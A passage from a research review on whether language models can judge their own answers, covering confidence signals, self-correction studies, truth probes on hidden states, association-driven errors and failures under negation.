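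This doesn't necessarily mean that Gemma favours its own work. Its own errors came from questions it couldn't answer, while the other wrong answers covered all the questions, most of which it had answered correctly. When it rejected and replaced one of those other wrong answers, its replacement was right 83% to 89% of the time.

Gemma's rejection of 69% of the plausible wrong answers is still impressive, and it is what we would expect if the model compares an answer with what it has stored. That comparison doesn't require a second signal. If the model's most probable answer for the capital of Australia is "Canberra", its original probabilities are enough to reject "Sydney" when someone else suggests it. A first-order model can therefore judge claims about facts it knows. We can test for a second signal by checking whether the model can reject its own most probable answer using information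 that the log-probability doesn't capture.

### What the hidden state contains

Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state at the line break after the answer to see whether the verdict was already present before the model was asked for one. The probes predicted the model's later yes-or-no verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. Among wrong answers, their AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of log-probability and stated confidence. A classifier that used only the words and lengths of the question and answer got 0.564, so the probes weren't relying on simple features of the text.

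These probes mainly predict Gemma's verdict. Their scores had a correlation of 0.91 with how strongly Gemma preferred yes to no, but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. This shows that Gemma's verdict is largely set by the end of the answer, but it doesn't show that Gemma internally detects the errors it accepts.

Other probes predicted which changes to wrong answers would succeed, but with an AUROC of only 0.614. Log-probability, stated confidence and the strength of the verdict did no better than guessing, even in combination. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the hidden state encodes whether the model has the knowledge to fix an error. The effect is statistically significant but weak.

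The prediction was much better for the wrong answers written by GPT-4o, with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.86. This task may be easier because the probe only has to detect whether Gemma can answer the question at all.

The researchers then tested whether the hidden state at the line break affects the verdict. On 1,000 questions, they replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other trials, so the model no longer had the answer. Its sensitivity fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring only the original layer-30 state at the line break raised sensitivity to 0.89, recovering about three quarters of the loss. Restoring the state at the next token had no effect, although probes could predict the verdict from that state too.

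However, replacing the state at the line break with an average, which removes its information and leaves everything else intact, hardly changed the sensitivity. Doing this to the last token of the answer instead reduced the sensitivity to around zero at some layers. At layer 27, the sensitivity was 0.82 with only the last answer token disrupted and 0.31 with both disrupted. So the state at the line break can support the verdict but isn't necessary, because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

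These interventions don't show whether the restored state contains a finished judgement or the answer itself, which the model then evaluates at later tokens. The earlier experiment that swapped states between questions supports the first possibility for confidence ratings, but nobody did the same swap for yes-or-no verdicts.

Qwen 2.5 7B gave similar results on 3,500 trivia questions:

| | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
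| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, first attempt | 75.5% | 58.5% |
| Accuracy, second attempt | 79.2% | 63.2% |
| Right answers accepted | 98% | 95% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 68% | 50% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.67 | 1.63 |
| Predicting verdicts on wrong answers: probe | 0.958 | 0.917 |
| Predicting verdicts on wrong answers: model's outputs | 0.715 | 0.646 |
| Predicting which changes succeed: probe | 0.614 | 0.679 |
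| Predicting which changes succeed: model's outputs | 0.475 | 0.575 |

The last four rows are AUROCs. Restoring the state at the line break also recovered about 70% of the lost sensitivity in Qwen.

The researchers repeated the test with Gemma on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They analysed only the "neither" cases because Gemma almost never changed its answer on the others. Its sensitivity was just 0.53. On wrong answers, its stated confidence barely predicted its verdicts (0.567), while the probe still reached 0.813. A probe trained on this task worked well on trivia (0.934), but one trained on trivia did poorly here (0.587), so the two tasks share only part of the signal.

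### Confidence that drives behaviour but says little about correctness

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, examined how models decide to abstain from answering. They turned 1,000 difficult factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options, and tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. In one phase the models had to choose an answer, and in another they could abstain by choosing a fifth option.

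GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Assuming it would otherwise have chosen the same answers, it withheld about 63% of its wrong answers and 53% of its right ones, which is only a slightly higher rate for the wrong answers.

The model's confidence in its original choice predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or topic did. To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers steered Gemma's hidden states at the last token before the answer. They added or subtracted the average difference between the states on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest steering towards low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

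The size of this effect is less surprising given how the researchers chose the direction. They defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The direction therefore partly represents the choice to answer, so we would expect steering along it to change how often the model abstains. Steering towards high confidence also lowered the share of Gemma's answers that were right, from 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme, because the model attempted more questions that it couldn't answer correctly.

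Stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for confidence based on log-probability. This again suggests a signal partly separate from the probability of the answer. But stated confidence was nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for confidence based on log-probability.

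A probe on Gemma's hidden state just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. The information it added beyond the two measures of confidence predicted abstention about as well as chance (0.51). Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the models act on their confidence, not on privileged access to whether they are right.

This seems at odds with Gemma's fairly high sensitivity on trivia. The abstention questions may have been harder, or it may matter that the model had to decide whether to abstain before it had committed to an answer. In either case, a second signal can influence what a model does without reliably indicating whether its answer is true.

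### Self-correction without outside feedback

If a model can judge its own answers, asking it to review them should improve its accuracy. Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when a model reviews and corrects its answer without outside help, such as search results or a signal that the answer is wrong. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that improvement with outside feedback doesn't show that a model can recognize its mistakes by itself.

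Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that earlier successes depended on such help. In those studies, the program checked each answer against the key and stopped the review as soon as the answer was right. Without this check, two rounds of review made the models less accurate:

| Model and questions | First answer | After review, no feedback | After review, stopping when right |
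| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

A simple formula explains most of this. If a share A of the first answers is right, and the review fixes a share f of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones, accuracy changes by

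(1 − A) · f − A · b.

Checking against the key sets b to zero, so accuracy can only rise. For GPT-4 on school mathematics, it rose by 2 points. Without the key, spoiling just 2.1% of the right answers would be enough to cancel that gain, and GPT-4 evidently spoiled more. (It answered only 200 of these questions, so the drop of 6.5 points represents 13 of them.)

Gemma improved on trivia because it started with more errors and rarely changed a right answer. Its strong bias towards yes makes it miss most of its mistakes, but also keeps it from changing right answers. Huang and colleagues prompted the models to look for problems, which probably made them more likely to change right answers, so the two results are compatible.

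Reviewing an answer also takes extra computation, which might help if used differently. Huang and colleagues had several copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers to school mathematics problems. With nine responses, debate reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. Part of the apparent benefit of criticism may therefore come from having more attempts.

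Other researchers argue that models can correct themselves. Kumaran and colleagues list several studies that found improvements, including *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024). Success may depend on the type of error. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and proposed that strong models make "deeper" errors that are harder to fix. We would expect something like this, since a strong model already gets the easier questions right, leaving only the hard ones to correct.

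Whether a model uses its ability to find errors also depends on its training. According to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), earlier work found that models correct errors in outside text more readily than errors in their own, and that adding the word "Wait" after an answer makes them correct more of their own errors. That work attributes the gap to instruction-tuning data, which contains few corrections. If so, a model may accept an error it has the information to reject, because assistants in its training examples rarely corrected themselves. The next-token account explains this habit well, but it doesn't explain where the information comes from.

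Reasoning models can reconsider an answer before giving it, and developers now use reinforcement learning to train self-correction directly. The evidence from 2025 on how well models correct themselves was still mixed. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first answer in a model's written reasoning with its final one and found that final accuracy depended mostly on whether the first answer was right. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where reflection would help most.

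*Illusions of reflection* (2025) used an open-ended task in which models had to produce or find questions for a reasoning test. Reflection improved the results, but 85% of repeated failures were of the same type as the original one. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini mentioned the rule against copying existing test questions while choosing a question that broke it. Reasoning models gained 4 percentage points from reflection and other models 11. The reasoning models showed no sign of an advantage, but 64 sessions are too few to show that they are worse at reflection. These studies are too old to show how well the reasoning models of late 2026 correct themselves.

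Kumaran and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, that reasoning models may have learned to use the signal at the end of an answer to decide when to backtrack.

### A second judgement or a second prediction?

Huang and colleagues explain their results in a way that supporters of the next-token account could adopt. They say that a well-trained model's first response should already be the best one for its prompt. Asking for a review adds more text to the prompt, and the model responds to the combination. By the same argument, Gemma's verdict on its answer is a second prediction from a longer text and would not require a separate faculty of judgement.

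Fleming and Daw describe a similar "postdecisional" model of human confidence, in which a person keeps collecting evidence after making a choice. Suppose the first signal is 0.5, so the person answers that the pattern is moving right, with 73% confidence. A further signal of −1.5 then brings the total to −1. Confidence in the answer falls to 1/(1 + e²), or 12%, and the person recognizes the mistake. This requires only more evidence of the same kind, not a separate system to monitor the one that made the choice. So error detection doesn't by itself prove that a language model has a second-order system.

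In a language model, the additional evidence has to come from what the model has stored, because nothing has entered the prompt except its own answer. The answer can give the model a new way to look up that information. Suppose a question asks who directed a certain film, and the model names a famous director. Once the name is in the text, the model can retrieve that director's films and find that the one in question isn't among them. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to the difference between recall and recognition in human memory. People often can't think of a name but can tell that a suggested one is wrong.

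If this is what happens, the verdict is both a second prediction and a comparison with stored knowledge, which fits the evaluative-access view. The next-token account requires the second prediction to depend only on the wording of the question and answer. The model rejected plausible wrong answers, and the classifier based on words and lengths performed poorly. Both results count against the next-token account, but the classifier was crude and couldn't measure how often a particular name and film occur together.

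The evidence for a second signal also has a gap. These experiments measure the log-probability of only one wording of an answer, but stated confidence could reflect the total probability of all wordings with the same meaning, which Nakkiran and colleagues estimated by sampling. If so, the apparent second signal would partly be a better measure of the answer's probability.

Kumaran and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question, but used these samples to calculate how often the model was right. Counting how often the samples agreed with the model's original answer would be a better test. If this agreement were as good as Gemma's stated confidence at predicting which wrong answers Gemma rejects, there would be much less reason to believe that Gemma judges its answers separately from the probability of the words.

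Even a separate evaluation uses the same weights as the answer. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will probably retrieve the same false claim when it checks its answer. This may be one reason Gemma accepted more than two thirds of its own errors.

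## Do the signals inside a model track truth, or only recall?

The hidden state after Gemma's answers predicted Gemma's own verdict on them much better than it predicted whether they were right. Earlier researchers had looked for a signal for truth itself. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did so without labels. They wrote out each yes-or-no question with both answers and looked for a direction in the hidden states that classified one version as true and the other as false. Averaged over five models, this method picked the right answer 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used sentences labeled true or false. They wrote 6,084 of them on six topics, trained a small neural network on the hidden states from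 five topics, and tested it on the sixth. It classified 71% to 83% of the sentences correctly, depending on the language model. When they asked one of these models directly, with a few solved examples in the prompt, it got only 54% right.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found a truth direction in Llama 2 models by subtracting the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones. They read the states at the punctuation mark that ends each statement. Probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary in the two larger models. The researchers then added a truth direction learned from statements about cities to the 13-billion-parameter model's states for false statements, such as the claim that "fruta" means "goat". This moved the model's verdict 85% of the way to its usual verdict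 on true statements. Subtracting the direction from the states for true statements moved the verdict 97% of the way towards "false".

### What a probe learns from its examples

The main objection to this work is that a probe learns whatever distinguishes the true sentences from the false ones in its training data. If the true sentences are also more familiar or more probable, the probe may be detecting familiarity or probability instead. Marks and Tegmark mention that some earlier probes failed on sentences containing "not", which suggests they had learned something other than truth.

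Leaving out the labels doesn't solve the problem. Burns and colleagues' method gives a probability p₁ that the version with "yes" is true and p₂ that the version with "no" is true, and it minimizes

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The left-hand term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the right-hand term penalizes indecision. If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25. But the loss is also low for any other property that exactly one of the two answers has, such as being the answer most people would give. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) raises this objection, arguing that the most prominent difference that remains after correcting for the words "yes" and "no" may not be knowledge. The method also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever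 choice gave the higher accuracy.

Marks and Tegmark ruled out one alternative, that their probes only detect probable text. Llama 2 tends to give true statements about cities a higher probability than false ones, but when the statements are negated, it tends to give the false ones a higher probability. For example, "France" is the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", although it makes the sentence false. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance at telling true from false on some of these statements.

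Marks and Tegmark's causal evidence is less clear. Adding a direction learned from probable text also moved the smaller model's verdicts on false statements 70% of the way toward "true", and they couldn't explain why. They ran this test on statements about Spanish vocabulary, where truth and probability are almost perfectly correlated, so it can't separate the two well.

Another possible explanation, suggested by Marks and Tegmark, is that models represent how closely two things are associated, such as Beijing and China. This would be enough to separate many of the true and false sentences in these experiments. Azaria and Mitchell, for example, made most of their false sentences by taking a value from a random row of a table, which gave claims like "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". The false statements in Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial data were also random. A probe that only measured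 association could do well on such sentences and still classify "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" as true, because Obama and Chicago are closely associated.

### Mistakes that come from association

Cheang and colleagues tested whether probes can detect this kind of mistake. They turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into 12,293 unfinished sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B completed each one by greedy decoding. According to earlier research, a model that completes such a sentence correctly does so in three steps. The early layers gather information about Obama at the tokens of his name. Attention in the middle layers then carries this information to the last token of the prompt, where the later layers extract the city.

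The researchers interrupted this process to see which wrong answers depended on it. They blocked attention to the subject's name, so that the last token could no longer draw on it, and measured how much the probabilities for the next token changed. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the distributions P and Q before and after the block with their average M:

JS = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

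With this logarithm, the divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Suppose a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.7 normally and 0.1 when it can't use Obama's name. If we treat all other cities as one option, the divergence is 0.30. For an obscure person like Brenda Johnston, another of the paper's examples, the probability of "Portland" might fall only from 0.10 to 0.08, a divergence of about 0.001.

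Cheang and colleagues counted a wrong answer as association-driven if its divergence was above the average for the model's correct answers. By this standard, Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 association-driven wrong ones and 7,381 wrong ones without a strong association. Mistral's results were similar. Association-driven errors made up 14% of Llama's answers about the most popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, and 1% of its answers about the least popular.

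They then trained detectors to distinguish each type of error from correct answers. Three detectors used information from inside the model: the hidden state at the subject's name, the attention to the name, or the hidden state at the last token. The other two used the probability of the answer or the subject's popularity. The table shows their AUROCs.

| Detector | Llama: association-driven | Llama: no association | Mistral: association-driven | Mistral: no association |
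| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| State at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject's popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The detectors worked well on errors that didn't stem from the model's associations with the subject, but poorly on errors that did. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether its output is true.

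Part of this contrast follows from how the errors were sorted. If a model spreads its probability over many cities, blocking the subject's name usually can't change much, so the errors without association will mostly be unsure guesses. The association-driven errors will mostly be confident, like the correct answers. So we would expect the answer's probability to detect only the unsure guesses. A probe could still use some other sign of truth in the hidden state, but the best probe reached only 0.69. This suggests there is a little information about truth beyond confidence, but not enough to rely on.

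The researchers also tried to train Llama to refuse questions it would get wrong. Each training set had 1,000 questions that had led to one type of error, paired with refusals, and 1,000 that Llama had answered correctly, paired with its original answers. Llama refused 82% of new questions of the same type after training on errors without association, but only 33% after training on association-driven errors. Training on errors without association also didn't help Llama single out association-driven errors. It refused 28% of the questions that led to them and 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly.

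People also make mistakes based on association. Cheang and colleagues give "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as a correct completion, but he taught in Chicago and studied elsewhere.

### Neither true nor false

A probe trained only on true and false statements classifies a model's hidden state as one or the other, even when the model has no information about the subject. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) argue that probes need a third category for statements that the model's stored information neither supports nor contradicts. For this category, they used statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Their other statements were true and false claims about real cities, medicines and words.

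The study tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Older probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false, even with an added procedure that allowed "neither" when the evidence was unclear. Asking the models directly didn't work well either, because they tended to overuse one answer. Probes trained on all three categories did much better. Of these, the one that searched every token for the signal, rather than just the last, worked best on topics that weren't in its training data.

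A probe's labels also come from people, who may know things the model doesn't. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never learned anything about Bissau has no basis for distinguishing it from a true statement. Training a probe to label such a statement false fits the probe to the researchers' knowledge instead of the model's. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used invented names because they could be fairly sure no model had learned anything about them.

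However, a probe could recognize these statements just because the names look strange. Statements about real but obscure villages would better test whether the probe detects missing knowledge, and the researchers agree that their invented statements need further validation.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for "true" and "false" weren't exact opposites, and concluded that models don't represent truth along a single line. But including invented statements as a third category could produce this result by itself. Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates, one for truth and one for familiarity, with true statements at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and invented ones at (0, −1). The direction for "true" runs from the average of the false and invented statements, (−0.5, 0), to the true statements, so it is (1.5, 1). The direction for "false", calculated the same way,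 is (−1.5, 1). Although truth lies along a single line in this example, the two directions are about 113 degrees apart, not 180, because both also point away from the invented statements. So the finding is compatible with a single truth direction plus a separate familiarity signal.

The familiarity signal would fit Cheang and colleagues' results, because it could show that a model is guessing about Brenda Johnston but not that it is wrong about Obama.

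### Facts a model holds but doesn't state

The mistakes considered so far could all come from missing or misleading information, but a model may also have the right information and fail to produce it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They sampled 1,000 answers from each model to each of about 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels.

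They pair right answers with wrong ones and define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its hidden states. If the probe ranks the answers better than any score based on the outputs, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, so the name can mislead a model. These are Gemma's scores:

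| Answer | Correct? | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

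Gemma would almost always answer "BMW", but the probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones. Across models and question types, the probe's knowledge score was on average 40% higher than the best score based on outputs, which was always P(True). The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

For more than half of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, so the researchers added the correct answer to the list whenever the model hadn't produced it. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never given it in 1,000 attempts.

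The probe did better than the output scores in all 12 combinations of model and question type, which luck can't easily explain. Luck may explain some of the individual examples, though. If a model had produced only four different wrong answers, a random ranking would put the correct answer first one time in five. The Volvo example is also easier than it looks, because the correct answers repeat a word from the question.

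A probe can also rank the right answer first without classifying it as true. "Volvo Buses" received the highest probability, but it was only 0.465, so a 50% cutoff would have rejected every answer on the list. Gemma's hidden states contained enough information for the probe to rank Volvo above BMW, but this doesn't mean that Gemma internally treated "Volvo Buses" as true.

Hidden knowledge had limited practical use. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

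### When the output already contains the verdict

A probe can also beat a model's answers simply because the model gives the same answer every time. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked models whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The researchers made the other half invalid with one change to the meaning, such as adding "not" or swapping two names. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

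Most of this information reached the model's output, even though its answers didn't show it. The researchers measured the margin, which is the score for YES minus the score for NO just before the softmax. The margin was positive for every conclusion, so the model always said YES, but the margin tended to be larger for the valid ones. It separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89.

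The researchers then raised the cutoff for answering YES from a margin of zero to about 2.9, so YES had to be about 19 times as probable as NO. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81% on types of argument that they hadn't used to choose the cutoff. Four solved examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mainly by lowering the margins until about half were negative.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
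| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, best of YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's advantage over the margin nearly disappeared in the larger models. The 8-billion-parameter model gave worse free answers than the 4-billion one mainly because 113 of its responses contained neither YES nor NO.

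The same problem may partly explain why Gemma tends to accept its own wrong answers, since its cutoff was also far too favourable to "yes". A badly placed cutoff can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' results, though, because they compared how well P(True) and the probe ranked the answers to a question, and moving a cutoff doesn't change a ranking. Villuri and colleagues also put all the necessary premises in the prompt, so their task tests reasoning about a text more than knowledge stored in the weights.

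Their experiments also show that a probe can easily succeed for the wrong reason. When they hid the premises, a probe still scored 0.82, because many of the altered conclusions sounded implausible by themselves. For conclusions in which they had only swapped the roles of two things, it scored 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them, which is better evidence that the model compares the conclusion with the premises.

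A common way to study error detection is to have a model write answers, mark them as right or wrong, and train a probe to predict the marks. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) describes such a task. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions and found that ten visible features, such as length and format, predicted the marks at least as well as the hidden states. The wrong conclusions were often fragments, which are easy to recognize. Such visible cues are less of a problem when the answers are short names, as in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment.

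### Before and after the answer

These results seem to disagree about how much a model's hidden states reveal about its mistakes. But the researchers read the states at different points and tested them on different mistakes:

| Study | Where they read the state | What was false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marks and Tegmark | At the end of the statement | Simple statements, such as a wrong country or translation |
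| Cheang and colleagues | At the subject and just before the answer | The model's own errors, sorted by association |
| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad | At every token of the statement | Wrong pairings of real names, with invented names as a third category |
| Gekhman and colleagues | After the question and a proposed answer | Wrong answers sampled from the model |
| Kumaran and colleagues | At the line break after the answer | The model's own errors, not sorted by association |
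| Villuri and colleagues | At or just before the verdict | Conclusions with one change |

Cheang and colleagues read the hidden states before the model had given an answer. At the last token of "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the state largely determines which city comes next, but there is no finished claim to check yet. Their results therefore show that the hidden states contain little sign of an association-driven mistake before the model makes it, but not whether the model could detect the mistake afterwards.

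Kumaran and colleagues did look afterwards, and they checked whether the signal they found just measured how well Gemma knew the answer. They trained another probe, similar to P(IK), to estimate this. The signal still predicted which answers Gemma would change and which changes would succeed after they controlled for that estimate. They add that the directions for the two signals were almost perpendicular, but this is weak evidence that the signals are distinct, because two random directions in a 5,376-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular too.

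So the signal after the answer seems to contain more than recall of the subject. But Gemma still accepted 68% of its wrong answers. Some of these may have been association-driven, though probably not all, because in Cheang and colleagues' experiment such errors made up 16% of Llama's mistakes overall and about 29% of its mistakes on the most popular subjects. This comparison is rough, since the models and questions differed.

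The Volvo example hints that a model can recognize a mistake caused by association after the answer. The engine's name made "BMW" a tempting answer, but the probe ranked it below both correct answers once it could read the model's state after each answer. This is one example, and Gekhman and colleagues didn't sort the wrong answers by association, so we can't tell how often this happens.

To test this directly, researchers could sort the errors as Cheang and colleagues did, then read the model's states after its own answer and, for comparison, after the correct one. If Llama gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace, it may never have stored the birthplace, or it may have stored Honolulu but produced Chicago because that association is stronger. If it stored Honolulu, a probe that reads the state after each answer should score "Honolulu" higher than "Chicago". Without a stored birthplace, the model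 has nothing to compare the claim with, so no signal inside it can reliably reveal the mistake.

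## Does the judgement stay the same when the wording changes?

If a model judges a claim by what it knows, it should give the same verdict when the claim is paraphrased and the opposite verdict when the claim is negated. The verdict also shouldn't depend on whether the model has to answer with "Yes", "True" or the letter A.

Negation is a harder test than paraphrase. A model that called every sentence false would give all paraphrases the same verdict, but it would also call both a claim and its negation false.

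### Answers under negation

Current models still often make mistakes when a question contains the word "not". Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and negated them, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Almost any other city would be a correct answer, yet the eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. The figure was 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

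The six open models repeated their answers to the negated question more often when they had been more confident in them. If they were checking "Madrid" against the question, they should have repeated it less often when they knew the capital well. To find out why, Yoon and colleagues studied the internal computations of several of these models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. When Gemma gets a negated question right, the negation weakens the attention that retrieves "Madrid" and strengthens a default alternative of the same kind, such as "Paris". Research on human negation suggests that people retrieve "Madrid" and then rule it out, but Gemma doesn't seem to do this. If its tendency to answer "Madrid" is strong enough, the negation fails to suppress that answer.

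The questions are strange, though, and a model might treat the "not" as a mistake. They also require the model to give an answer rather than judge a claim, so a model that repeats "Madrid" might still reject the claim that Madrid is not the capital of Spain.

### Probes that fail on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested whether truth probes can handle negated claims. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA 30B, a base model, and wrote negated versions of some of the statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows how many statements the probes classified correctly, as a range across the three layers they used.

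| Topic | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training on another topic's negations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Guessing would give about 50%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would be wrong about a negated statement whenever it was right about the original, so it would score about 18% on the negated facts. The actual accuracy was 37–41%, between that 18% and the roughly 82% that a probe for truth should reach. The results in the last column are more worrying, because those probes were trained on the original version of every statement in the test, as well as hundreds of negated statements about the other topic.

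Burns and colleagues' method, which uses no labels, did no better. Its probes mostly learned to detect the word "not", and their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In the last layer, the probe gave an average probability of 0.97 to sentences without a negation and 0.04 to sentences with one, whether or not they were true. These averages still meet the method's requirements, because they add up to about 1 and neither is near 0.5.

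Part of the explanation may be which layer researchers read the hidden states from. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true sentences of this kind from false ones almost perfectly. But on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked nearly all the false sentences above the true ones, giving an AUROC close to 0. Probes from the middle layers worked on both types of sentence.

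An AUROC of 0 is as informative as an AUROC of 1, because the signal still separates true statements from false ones, only in reverse. The early signal behaves like a measure of whether the city and the country belong together. Paris and Australia don't, so "Paris is not in Australia" looks false. Later layers seem to take the "not" into account. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7, about 38% of the difference between true and false statements lay along a direction that flips under negation, and about 10% along one that doesn't. The shares were about equal at layer 12, and after that the direction that doesn't flip had the larger share. We would expect this order if the model compares the city with the country before it applies the negation.

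This doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they used layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. Their statements were also more varied, and their probes were small neural networks, which can pick up more accidental features of the training sentences than linear probes can. That flexibility may be why their probes failed even in late layers.

### Unfamiliar wording

A probe that fails on new wording may have learned the wrong thing, even if the hidden states still separate true statements from false ones. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by training a new probe for each kind of wording and testing it on the same kind. If a probe trained this way still does badly, the hidden states themselves must separate true and false statements less well with that wording.

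The researchers took statements from four sets of questions and altered them by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, translating them into French or Spanish, or changing the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*. They then measured each version's perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token. In the worked example, the three words "born in Honolulu" had an average loss of 0.84, so their perplexity is about 2.3. A higher perplexity means that the model gave the text a lower probability per token, so the text is probably less like its training data.

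On the original wording of Azaria and Mitchell's simple statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96. The scores fell as perplexity rose, and so did those of P(True), which uses the model's output. The same happened on the three other sets of questions and, to very different degrees, in all the model families. The slope of the decline was −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B, which is almost flat, and −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model. (Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardized, but a fully standardized slope with one predictor can't be below −1, so they are more useful for ranking models than for judging the size of the drop.)

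Missing knowledge doesn't explain the decline. When the researchers kept only the questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in their normal form, the scores started higher but fell at least as fast.

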